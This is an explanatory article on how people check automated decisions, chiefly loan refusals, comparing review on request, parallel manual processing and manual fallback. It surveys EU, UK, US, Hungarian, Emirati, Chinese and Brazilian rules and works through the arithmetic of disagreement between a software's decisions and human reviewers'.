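# Human Review and Parallel Manual Processing of Automated Decisions

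## What it means to check an automated decision by hand

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without anyone weighing the case before it takes effect. Banks refuse loans this way, insurers deny claims and online platforms block accounts. Because the software or its data can be wrong, institutions keep ways for a person to check the result, and in many places the law requires them to. In human review, a person examines an automated decision and has the power to change it. People also use the term for procedures with quite different purposes, and one procedure can easily catch an error that another misses.

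A hypothetical lender uses software to decide 10,000 loan applications a day. Its policy is to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 35% of monthly income. One applicant wants a loan with repayments of €800 a month. Her file lists her monthly income as €1,900, which puts the repayments at 42%, so the software refuses her within seconds. She actually earns €2,900, but someone mistyped a digit or an import routine garbled it. On her true income, the repayments would be about 28%, well within the lender's limit.

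### Three checks on one refusal

Review on request is meant to correct the decision in one person's case, and it begins when the applicant objects. *The list of processes where automated individual decision making is happening*, a public notice from the Baltic bank Luminor, describes this process for consumer loans. The software can refuse an application outright, but the customer can then ask for a manual review, and the reviewing employee can change the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "human intervention" in its draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer needs suitable training, the authority to change the outcome and access to the facts the system used.

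In parallel manual processing, the lender draws a sample from the day's applications, say 50, removes the software's results and gives the files to a loan officer, who decides each case from the same inputs. The lender then compares the two sets of results and calculates the disagreement rate, the share of compared cases in which the officer's and the software's decisions differ. Hiding the software's results helps prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who sees "refused" on the screen is apt to find reasons to refuse.

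Spot checks are meant to show how the software performs across many cases. The applicant has a one in 200 chance of being in that day's sample, and she may never learn that she was. For this reason, the ICO does not accept spot checks as a substitute for human intervention. The right to intervention belongs to the person affected, who must be able to start the review herself.

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes some parts of such a comparison. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. At this lender, 10% would mean 1,000 files a day. Including approvals is sensible because people rarely complain about loans they should not have received.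 But an auditor who reads a decision log sees the machine's answer and so does not decide the case afresh. The checklist comes closer to that when it suggests having more than one person independently oversee high-stakes decisions, with a documented tie-breaker to settle disagreements.

Manual fallback means that people take over the decisions when the automated system stops or fails, or when the customer refuses it. If the lender's system goes down an hour before the applicant submits her form, a loan officer decides her case with no machine result to review or compare. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists several options: a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence, an agreed "stand-in" time while developers repair it, and a move to a hybrid or fully manual model if the service fails. Fallback can also apply to a single customer.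 When Luminor's software cannot match a customer's face to the photograph on an identity document, the bank asks the customer to come in and be identified in person.

Manual fallback lets a lender keep processing loans during an outage, but it doesn't check the refusals the software has already issued. It also works only if staff can still decide a case unaided. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends periodically testing operators without the system's support to guard against blind trust in it. The lender could use the same test to find out whether its officers could cope with an outage.

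### Approval beforehand, and watching the totals

These checks differ from approval by a person before a decision takes effect. With approval, the software might recommend refusing a loan, and a loan officer considers the recommendation before the applicant hears anything. The main advantage is that an operator can still step in before the output harms anyone, which is why the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on this stage. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that under UK law, a decision is solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement requires someone with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. If the loan officer has all of these and uses them, the lender's decision is no longer solely automated.

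An organisation chart cannot show whether a human reviewer really makes the decision. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and that deployers should presume this wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. Luminor's leasing business is a borderline case. The bank sends negative results to employees, who can change them, without waiting for a customer to complain. This is prior approval if the employee acts before the customer hears of the refusal, and a review on the bank's own initiative if the employee acts afterwards. The bank's notice does not specify when the employee acts.

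Monitoring is different again because the lender tracks overall statistics, such as its approval rate, its average score, or how often reviewers override the machine's result. A sudden drop in approvals from 60% to 45% would show that something had broken. One wrong digit in one file moves the approval rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. Monitoring is better at catching faults that affect many files at once, such as an import routine that garbles the income of everyone on a particular payroll. Individual reviews can also contribute to monitoring. The ICO advises organisations to analyse the outcomes of these reviews, because frequent changes to challenged decisions may indicate a fault in the system.

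### What "the same inputs" includes

To decide the applicant's case again as it stood, the lender needs her application form and the other data the software read at the time, including the credit bureau's report, which may be different a week later. It also needs the rules that were in force. Suppose the lender raises its limit from 35% to 45% a month later. An officer who applies the new limit to the old file will approve the loan at 42%, and the lender will log a disagreement caused only by the change of policy. A time stamp on the data lets the lender find the version of the rules that applied.

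The model version matters less to the loan officer, who is not running the model. It matters when her answer differs from the software's and someone has to find out why, or when the lender wants to rerun the software. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, include inputs, outputs, time stamps, system versions and any exceptional occurrences among the records worth keeping. They insist on recording what happened in each case, since daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. They also warn against logging everything, which uses storage, endangers privacy and can overwhelm a reviewer.

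A small change to a model can prevent an auditor from reproducing an old decision. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a credit experiment on data from the scoring company FICO, in which a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, across the policy threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original denial, and that model's explanation does not account for it. Han proposes preserving the applicant's data, the exact policy version and the responses that outside services returned at the time.

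Even stored inputs and fixed settings do not guarantee an exact repeat if the software includes a large language model. A conventional scoring formula returns the same score for the same numbers every time. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five language models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition and the sampling temperature set to zero, which removes deliberate randomness. Two small models gave identical output every time, but a 120-billion-parameter model did so in only 12.5% of runs (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). The tasks were answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and composing database queries. Because the study measured whether the text was identical, it does not show how often a loan decision would change. One known cause of the variation is that the server groups requests into batches, and the size of the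 batch slightly changes the numbers it computes. For methods that are not deterministic, the assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends also storing the intermediate results of the computation and checking whether logged random seeds are enough to reproduce them.

Rerunning an old automated decision gets harder for a lender as time passes. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that providers of hosted language models retire old versions on a few months' notice. Manufacturers of medical devices, by contrast, must keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants. A firm that keeps records for that long can still have the inputs after the model is gone. A person can then check the decision by hand, using the data and the rules.

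*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Where re-derivation is impossible, the record should at least state why. Brandes applied this standard to the public database in which online platforms file their reasons for removing content or restricting accounts under the EU's Digital Services Act. The database has no field for four of Brandes's ten questions: whether anyone could re-derive the decision, how to challenge it, why the matter was open to dispute, and what the result depends on. Of 25 statements from 25 platforms, only two touched on any of these matters in their free text. This figure is an indication at best, because the sample is small and a language model did the coding, with Brandes checking it.

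### Re-running the file and reopening the case

Brandes also warns that a false record can pass every mechanical check. The refused applicant's file, for example, is complete, in the right format and easy to re-run, but it is wrong.

If the lender runs the software again, it gets €1,900, 42% and a refusal. If a loan officer decides the same file in parallel, she does the same division and also refuses, so the lender logs an agreement. Both results are correct for the file but wrong for the applicant. Repeating a decision on the same inputs tests whether the software applied the right rule correctly to the figures it had, not whether those figures were right. The test is still useful, because the loan officer's answer would probably have exposed the error if the software had read the wrong field or used last year's limit. But even a perfect repeat doesn't show that the software decides well.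 Han reports a system that reproduced its results perfectly on real credit applications but had lost the ability to tell one case from another.

Suppose the applicant then sends in a payslip. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider both the data the system used and any further evidence the person supplies. The reviewer replaces €1,900 with €2,900, gets 28% and approves the loan. This review found that the original outcome was wrong, but it did not test the software, which had processed the incorrect figure correctly. If the lender logs the case as a software error, its engineers will look for the fault in the wrong place.

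The boundary is a little less sharp than this suggests, because a person may notice inconsistencies. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with the income a claimant declared, and argues that such a system should alert a human operator and hand over the case if necessary. If the lender's file held bank statements showing €2,900 arriving every month, an attentive officer might catch the discrepancy that the software missed because it looked at a single field. But if €1,900 is the only figure in the file, the officer has nothing to compare it with.

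English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, makes a related distinction. Cobbe and colleagues explain that courts generally review whether the process behind a decision was correct, not whether the outcome was right. This review covers more than a re-run would, because a decision-maker may not rely on relevant information that is factually inaccurate. A public lender could lose a case solely because it used the wrong income, even if its software applied the rule correctly.

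The review therefore depends heavily on what the applicant knows. She will send a payslip only if she suspects that her income is the problem. For a loan decision, the ICO suggests that a person might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. A letter that states only that she failed to meet the lending criteria doesn't tell her whether her income was the problem. If applicants never object, their recorded incomes will stay wrong unless the lender also asks some of the people in its sample for payslips.

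### Auditors and system changeovers

Auditors were checking work by redoing it long before lending was automated, and they call this reperformance. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, defines it as the auditor independently carrying out a procedure or control that company staff originally performed. If a clerk is supposed to match every invoice to a delivery note before paying it, the auditor matches a set of invoices herself. Parallel manual processing is the same check applied to work done by software instead of a clerk. The standard distinguishes reperformance from recalculation, which checks only the arithmetic, and from inspection, such as looking for a signature that shows authorisation. It also lists inquiry, which means questioning knowledgeable people, but states that asking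 the company's own staff is never sufficient by itself to show that a control works.

Auditors have also long faced the wrong-income problem. The PCAOB requires them to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces, or the controls over it, before relying on it. It also generally ranks evidence from knowledgeable independent sources above evidence from inside the company, and a payslip from the applicant's employer is the stronger kind. Under the same standard, an auditor who selects items because they look suspicious may not project the results onto the whole population. A lender that reviews only contested refusals faces much the same limit in drawing conclusions about all 10,000 of its daily decisions.

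The other precedent comes from information technology. An organisation that replaces its payroll system often runs the old and new systems side by side for a few months, feeds both the same data and compares the payslips. When the results match well enough, it switches the old system off. The comparison assumes the old system is correct, so a new system that repeats an old mistake will pass. While both are running, the old system can also take over if the new one breaks down.

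A lender that moves from loan officers to software can run both in parallel at launch and stop when the changeover ends. However, the lender's rules, applicants and model continue to change after that. In parallel manual processing, loan officers keep deciding a small sample of applications by hand for as long as the software is in use, and they compare their decisions with the software's. These officers are also the people the lender would call on in an outage.

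## What the rules require and the reasons given for them

Laws on automated decisions mostly give people a right to have a person review their case after they object. Financial supervisors add expectations about records, reproducible results and what a lender does when its system breaks down. Parallel manual processing is almost entirely missing from both the laws and the supervisors' texts.

### Review on request

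Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The law's recitals, which explain its provisions, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate such a decision when this is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

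Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on paper a lender could avoid it by having a loan officer confirm every refusal. The Court of Justice of the EU closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it computes a score and a lender draws strongly on that score, even though the lender formally makes the final choice.

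EU consumer credit rules also cover partly automated assessments. Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on credit agreements for consumers* (2023) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it still applies when a loan officer works from a computed score. The applicant can demand human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell her this, along with her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023), a post on the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow.

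Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no minimum qualifications for the reviewer. It also does not require the lender to give the case to someone other than the employee who handled the refusal. National legislators can fill these gaps, but a borrower's right may then be stronger in one member state than in another.

For the applicant whose file shows €1,900 instead of €2,900, other parts of Article 18 may matter more. The lender must use accurate information and verify it appropriately, where necessary against independent documents. A lender that refused her on an unchecked figure may have broken this rule before any review began. The reviewer can't be lenient, because the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates she is likely to repay.

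Under the directive, a lender also may not cancel a loan, or change it to the borrower's detriment, on the grounds that it assessed her incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. Apart from that exception, a review can reverse a wrong refusal but not a wrong approval. If the lender finds wrong approvals in a sample of its decisions, it can still fix the software for later applicants.

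The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles. Firms may now make solely automated decisions from most kinds of data without meeting one of the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In every case, the firm must still give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

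Businesses must follow California's rules on automated decisions from January 2027. Consumers can opt out of having technology make certain significant decisions about them, such as those on lending, housing or employment. However, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A lender with 10,000 applications a day will almost certainly prefer the appeal, since it takes up staff time only when someone objects. Many bank loans fall outside the rules because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law.

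Supervisors tend to expect much the same, with less legal force. Magyar Nemzeti Bank, Hungary's central bank and banking supervisor, issued *Recommendation No 13/2025 on the digital transformation of credit institutions* (2025). Under point 23.8, a bank should run a priority contact channel, with staff who understand AI, through which customers can start a review of any decision that directly affects them and involves an AI system. The recommendation has applied since 1 April 2026. It is not binding, but the central bank checks compliance during audits.

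In 2021, the Central Bank of the UAE and three other supervisors in the United Arab Emirates jointly issued *Guidelines for Financial Institutions Adopting Enabling Technologies*, which told firms to let customers request reviews of decisions made by AI. The central bank followed with a guidance note in February 2026. *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the note as non-binding and says that customers can use it to request human review, challenge an AI-driven decision and correct inaccurate data. Correcting the data would be most useful to the applicant with the wrong income. Another law firm, Hadef & Partners, considers a fully automated credit decision unlikely to satisfy the supervisor if no human can intervene (*AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026*, 2026).

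The rules that apply also depend on how simple the software is. The Hungarian recommendation takes its terms from the EU's AI Act, whose recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the hypothetical lender's 35% limit. If the software only divides repayments by income, the applicant can probably rely on the GDPR and the credit directive, which cover any automated processing, but perhaps not on the Hungarian review channel.

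### When a person's involvement is meaningful

Regulators have had to define real human participation in a decision because so much depends on whether it took place. Under joint guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person providing it must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

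The UK's 2025 act requires anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. An officer who confirms a refusal based almost entirely on a profile will therefore find it harder to show that her involvement was meaningful.

The ICO's criteria of competence, information, time and authority are easiest to understand when one is missing. If the lender's officers must confirm 400 refusals in an eight-hour shift, they have 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to divide €800 by €1,900, but not to read three months of bank statements or telephone the applicant, however well trained an officer is and whatever authority she has.

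The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention puts more weight on the organisation around the reviewer. It groups its conditions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. A capable loan officer may still confirm refusals without properly checking them if her screen shows little more than a red label, or if her manager judges her by files per hour. More training wouldn't help, so under the Dutch approach the lender has to change its screen design and targets.

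California's definition is narrower. The person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The definition sets no separate time requirement. The officer with 72 seconds per file could meet the requirements for competence and authority, and a dispute would then centre on whether she had analysed the output and other relevant information.

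According to Pinsent Masons, the UAE's 2026 note classifies oversight by how involved the person is. A human "in the loop" approves or rejects the AI's recommendation, a human "on the loop" monitors an autonomous system and can step in, and a human "out of the loop" has no direct involvement. Firms should use the last arrangement only for low-risk, non-material processes. These labels are useful in a policy document, but they don't describe the quality of the review, since an officer with 400 refusals to confirm still counts as "in the loop".

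None of these tests includes a number, such as a minimum share of machine results that reviewers must change. That is probably wise, because an officer who changes no refusals in a month may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be making very few mistakes. To find out which, the lender could give her a sample of files with the results removed and see whether she reaches the same decisions. No rule requires this, but it would be better evidence of meaningful involvement than a training certificate.

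### Oversight by design and reproducible results

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a system more than any single case. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, these duties start on 2 December 2027. Article 14 doesn't give a refused applicant a right to a review, so a lender could arguably comply with it without anyone ever reviewing the application.

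The Hungarian central bank is more concrete about checking results afterwards. Under point 19.3 of its recommendation, a bank should ensure that it can reproduce the outputs of AI systems it develops or buys, at least in their essential content and in proportion to the technology. The reference to essential content helps with large language models, which Khatchadourian and Franco found may word an answer differently on every run. A bank could presumably meet the expectation if the wording of a refusal letter varied between runs, but not if the same file led to a refusal on one run and a loan on another.

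The Emirati guidelines of 2021 go into more detail on records. Where relevant, firms should keep audit logs, make decisions traceable, record every version of a model including its code, and archive the datasets used to develop or retrain it. They should keep all this for at least five years. The list covers individual applicants less thoroughly than the model, so an auditor might have the right version of the software but lack the credit bureau's report as it stood on the day of the decision. The EU credit directive partly fills this gap by requiring lenders to document and keep the information about income, expenses and finances used in the assessment.

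Frederik Bisbjerg, who runs a motor-claims company in Dubai, interprets the 2026 note and other Emirati rules more strictly. He thinks an insurer must log the inputs, model version, output, confidence score and time of every high-impact decision, as well as the action that followed. He says most insurers don't keep records this detailed. His company sells claims handling with a documented trail, so he benefits if insurers believe him, but his list is close to what anyone would need to repeat a decision.

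Point 19.12 of the Hungarian recommendation covers malfunctions, including anything an AI system does that the bank didn't intend. The bank should have procedures for restoring the service and for reviewing decisions made with the system's help during the fault. The review protects people who never complained. If an import routine garbled incomes for three days, the hypothetical lender would review as many as 30,000 applications. Under a separate point, it should also explain to customers how the error affected them.

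The wording does not specify who must do the review. A bank could run all 30,000 applications through the repaired software and send only the changed results to its staff, which would be quick and, for a fault in the import routine, probably accurate. The provision also applies only once the bank knows that something went wrong. It does not cover a single mistyped digit in one file, because that is not a system malfunction.

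### A manual alternative

Some customers would prefer that no machine decide their case. Under point 23.8 of the Hungarian recommendation, they can ask whether AI supports a product or process and what alternatives with human handling exist. This is only a right to information, so a bank with no manual route could answer that it has none.

However, in the same document the central bank considers it good practice to price digital services more favourably than in-person applications, to encourage customers to use them. A borrower who wants a person to decide may therefore have to pay for it. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Recommendation No 4/2021 on the digital transformation of credit institutions* (2021), which the current text replaced, contained the same advice.

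Accounts of the UAE's 2026 note differ on how firmly it supports an alternative to AI decisions. Bisbjerg reports that other arrangements should exist for consumers who don't want an AI decision. Pinsent Masons reports only that firms should consider an opt-out where appropriate, in light of the possible risks to the customer. On the weaker reading, a firm that considered an opt-out and rejected it for good reasons would still have followed the note.

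Institutions also need a manual fallback for outages, whether or not any customer asks for it. Under the 2021 Emirati guidelines, firms should be able to suspend an important AI application promptly and should review their contingency measures, such as human intervention and conventional processes. The 2026 note, in the passage Bisbjerg quotes, requires firms to keep the "clear and immediate ability, with human intervention, to cease use" of a system. He infers that they also need a documented route to human handling that keeps the service running, but the quoted passage covers only the ability to stop the system. A lender could have that ability without having staff ready to process applications, though it would then struggle to meet the 2021 guidelines on contingency measures.

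The continuity provisions in Hungary's 2021 recommendation covered only equipment. Banks were to describe their redundant IT systems and explain any area where they had none. The 2025 text keeps these provisions and adds the procedures for AI malfunctions, but it still has no provision for keeping enough loan officers to work through an outage.

### A second decision on the same inputs

China's banking regulator came fairly close to requiring parallel manual processing in its 2020 interim measures on commercial banks' internet loans. Banks must supplement automatic approval by risk models with manual review and verification, and they must specify what triggers it. For example, a bank might send a file to an employee when the loan is unusually large or the data conflict. The purpose is to catch doubtful cases. Triggers are good for that but much less useful for estimating how often the model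 errs, because files that set off no trigger never reach a person. The measures also do not require the bank to hide the model's result from the employee.

The AI Act contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which doesn't apply to loans. When a system matches someone's face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Both people start from the system's answer, so the rule requires two confirmations of the match rather than a fresh decision.

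The Hungarian recommendation suggests a check similar to parallel processing, but only for training data. When staff label examples for a model to learn from, such as marking past applications as good or bad risks, the central bank considers it good practice to have several people validate the labels and to document how often they agree. It does not suggest comparing people's decisions with the model's once the model is in use. Its closest advice is to introduce AI in phases with continuous backtesting, which means comparing the system's earlier outputs with what later happened, and to have an independent firm audit the system. The superseded 2021 recommendation has no chapter on AI and does not require parallel processing either. It encouraged banks to automate more of their risk controls, including customer due diligence.

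So none of these laws and supervisory texts requires a lender to have someone decide the same case manually, in parallel, from the same inputs. They represent only a few of the world's financial supervisors, and how common such a duty is elsewhere is unknown. On this evidence, parallel manual processing appears to be an institution's choice, and lenders and customers have reason to doubt claims that regulators generally require it.

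A lender may still need parallel manual processing to meet a more general duty. The Emirati guidelines suggest monitoring false positive and false negative rates to detect unfair results. A lender can count the approved borrowers who failed to repay, but it can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, because they never got the money. An officer's independent decision on the refused applications doesn't settle that question, but it gives the lender a second opinion to compare with the automated decision.

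Even a voluntary sample needs a legal basis. The Hungarian central bank states that its recommendation does not authorise banks to process personal data, so a lender that shows 50 applicants' files to an extra employee must still justify this under data protection law.

### What each reason supports

The authors of these rules give several reasons for them, and the reasons don't all point to the same check.

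The most obvious reason is to find errors. The GDPR's recitals say that those who profile people should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of error. Review on request is better suited to the €1,900 mistake, because the applicant is the person most likely to know her real income. Parallel manual processing of a random sample is better suited to finding a fault in the software itself, because the sample also includes wrong approvals, which nobody complains about.

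A right to contest a decision is useful only if the person knows what to contest and someone can change the decision. This is why the credit directive combines the review with an explanation and a chance to be heard. Parallel processing barely helps here, because the applicant can't start it. Reproducible records help because a reviewer who can't establish what the software did will have trouble explaining it to the applicant.

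In 1992, while preparing the forerunner of Article 22, the European Commission feared that a computer's output would look so objective that officials would give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. The Emirati guidelines address the same worry by making directors and senior managers accountable for AI decisions, including those a system makes on the firm's behalf. Accountability requires records and reproducible results above all, because a board can't answer for a decision that nobody can reconstruct. It also gives directors a reason to want parallel processing, because they can learn more about their software from the disagreement rate in an unselected sample than from resolved complaints.

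The need to keep a service running is a reason for manual fallback but for little else. A bank can have an excellent complaints team and still be unable to process applications when its software stops. Parallel processing also helps prepare staff for an outage, because officers who regularly decide files by hand stay in practice. Review on request prepares them less well, because the reviewer normally starts from an existing decision.

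The remaining reason is respect for the person. On this view, someone whose life a decision seriously affects is entitled to have another person consider her circumstances, whether or not the decision changes. Article 22 fits this idea well because it gives people a right against the automated decision itself, without requiring them to show that it was wrong. Respect supports review on request and, even more directly, a manual alternative from the start. It doesn't support blind sampling, which uses a person's file to test the software.

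If the software decides better than the reviewer, respect for the applicant and accuracy can call for different rules. Suppose a lender could show that its officers are wrong more often than right when they change a refusal. If review is meant to find errors, the lender should restrict it to cases with new evidence. But an applicant can still insist on being heard by a person if the purpose is respect, even though the average result would be slightly worse. Legislators have mostly avoided choosing between the two purposes. *CBUAE Issues Guidance Note to Protect Consumers* (2026), a press release from the Central Bank of the UAE, mentions consumer rights, trust, financial stability and human oversight without ranking them for cases where they conflict.

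### Brazil's veto of mandatory human review

Brazil rejected a requirement that the reviewer of an automated decision be human. Its general data protection law of 2018 originally gave people a right to have a natural person review decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2018, a provisional measure removed the words "by a natural person". Congress restored the requirement in 2019, in a paragraph that left the details to the national data protection authority. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July, and Congress did not override the veto.

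The veto message argued that requiring human review of every solely automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It also predicted that lenders' risk analysis would suffer and that they would offer less credit on worse terms, with effects on inflation and monetary policy. The message gave no estimates of these effects.

The start-up argument has some force. If the hypothetical lender refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 daily applicants and 2% of those refused object, it would have 80 reviews a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 27 hours, or roughly four officers' work. A large bank could easily absorb that work, but it would strain a young company that handles the same volume with ten employees.

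But the calculation also undermines the veto's premise, because the cost depends on how many people object, and the right covered only those who asked. The vetoed paragraph also required the authority to take account of a company's nature and size or the volume of its data processing, so regulators could have given start-ups lighter duties. European lenders had been working under Article 22 for more than a year when the president signed the veto. Their experience makes a threat to monetary policy look far-fetched, though it doesn't prove that human review is harmless to lending, because nobody can observe the European credit market without it.

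Critics of the veto also object that an automated review will repeat the original system's mistakes. It will if the company runs the file again with the same data, since €1,900 will produce another refusal. But if the applicant could upload a payslip and the software read €2,900 from it, the system would calculate 28% and approve the loan with no employee involved. For a clear factual error, the chance to correct the data matters more than whether a person or a machine redoes the calculation.

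The case for human review is stronger when the software cannot take in what the applicant wants to explain. A loan applicant's income, for example, might have fallen for two months because of an illness that is now over. An automated review can take this into account only if someone anticipated it and wrote a rule, whereas a loan officer can read the doctor's letter and decide what it means for her income over the next three years. Brazilians kept the right to request a review, but the company can leave that review to software. They also kept the right to receive information about the criteria behind a decision. If a company withholds that information as a trade secret, the national authority may audit its processing for discrimination.

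## What a disagreement between machine and reviewer proves

A lender that chooses parallel manual processing will soon have a list of cases in which a loan officer and the software reached different results. In a yes/no decision, a disagreement proves only that one of the two is wrong, so the lender can't treat the list as a record of software errors. Agreement proves even less, because both can be wrong in the same way.

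### The arithmetic of disagreement

Call the machine's error rate m and the human's h. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the officer is just as likely to slip on a file the software got wrong as on any other. Their results differ when the machine is wrong and the officer right, which happens in a share m(1 − h) of cases, or when the officer is wrong and the machine right, which happens in a share h(1 − m). The disagreement rate D is therefore:

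D = m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

Suppose the hypothetical lender had officers decide all 10,000 of a day's applications again, and that the software is wrong on 2% of them and the officers on 5%. The software makes 200 errors, and the officers get 190 of those files right. The officers make 500 errors, and the software gets 490 of those right. The two therefore disagree on 680 files, or 6.8%. On the other 10 files both are wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong one, so the lender records those files as agreements.

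The software is wrong in only 28% of these disagreements. That share depends on how often the software errs compared with the officers. If the officers' error rate were 1%, there would be 296 disagreements, and the software would be wrong in two thirds of them.

The lender can't work out m from D unless it knows h. A disagreement rate of 6.8% fits software that errs 2% of the time and officers who err 5% of the time, but it fits equally well if the two figures are swapped. Even a small mistake about h changes the estimate of m. A lender that put its officers' error rate at 4% would calculate 3.0% for the software, and one that put it at 6% would calculate 0.9%.

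A lender that treats its officers' decisions as correct will report a software error rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. Medical statisticians have long known about this mistake. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when researchers take the physician's diagnosis as the truth. Walter and Irwig describe a similar temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with junior students.

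So someone has to adjudicate a disagreement before it counts against the machine. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, says in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests that a new test will agree poorly with an older one whether it is better or worse, and that no statistical method can tell which. The FDA prefers to compare the new test with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth. For the lender, that might be a third officer with the written policy and enough time to check the documents. Adjudicators make mistakes too. One who errs in 5% of the 680 disagreements would attribute about 25 of the officers' errors to the software and miss about 10 of the software's own.

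The lender can draw some conclusions without an adjudicator. Each disagreement contains exactly one error, so the software and the officers made at least 680 errors between them, and one side made at least 340. If the lender wanted both error rates below 3%, at least one is too high, though it can't tell which. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses similar reasoning to build alarms for language models that grade other models' answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of people each graded 25 pairs of answers. The paper shows, from the tally of each side's grades alone, that at least one grader was right at most about 46% of the time on one of the three possible grades. If two graders agree completely, this reasoning can't rule out any possibility, including that both are always wrong.

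### Errors that both sides make

The assumption that officers and software make errors independently is often a poor one, because a file that the software gets wrong may well be hard for a person too. Suppose the officers still make 500 errors, but 100 of them are now on the 200 files that the software got wrong.

| Out of 10,000 cases | Independent errors | Officers also wrong on half of the software's errors |
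|---|---|---|
| Only the software wrong | 190 | 100 |
| Only the officers wrong | 490 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Both right | 9,310 | 9,400 |
| Disagreements | 680 | 500 |

The disagreement rate falls from 6.8% to 5.0%, although neither side makes fewer errors. A manager would probably be pleased to see this fall. Even if the lender adjudicated every disagreement perfectly, it would find only 100 of the software's 200 errors. In the extreme case, the officers repeat all 200. All 300 disagreements are then officers' mistakes, and the software appears to have made no errors.

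The general formula is D = m + h − 2b, where b is the share of cases in which both are wrong. If the two make errors independently, b equals m × h, which is 0.1% in the example. Without that assumption, the lender has to find b some other way.

The best-known test of independence used computer programs instead of loan officers. In N-version programming, separate programmers write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. The method depends on the versions rarely failing together. Knight and Leveson tested whether this was true in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the project, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.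 Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed in about 130 cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

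About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing has the same effect on lending software, the errors that remain in a well-tested system may be the ones a person is most likely to repeat.

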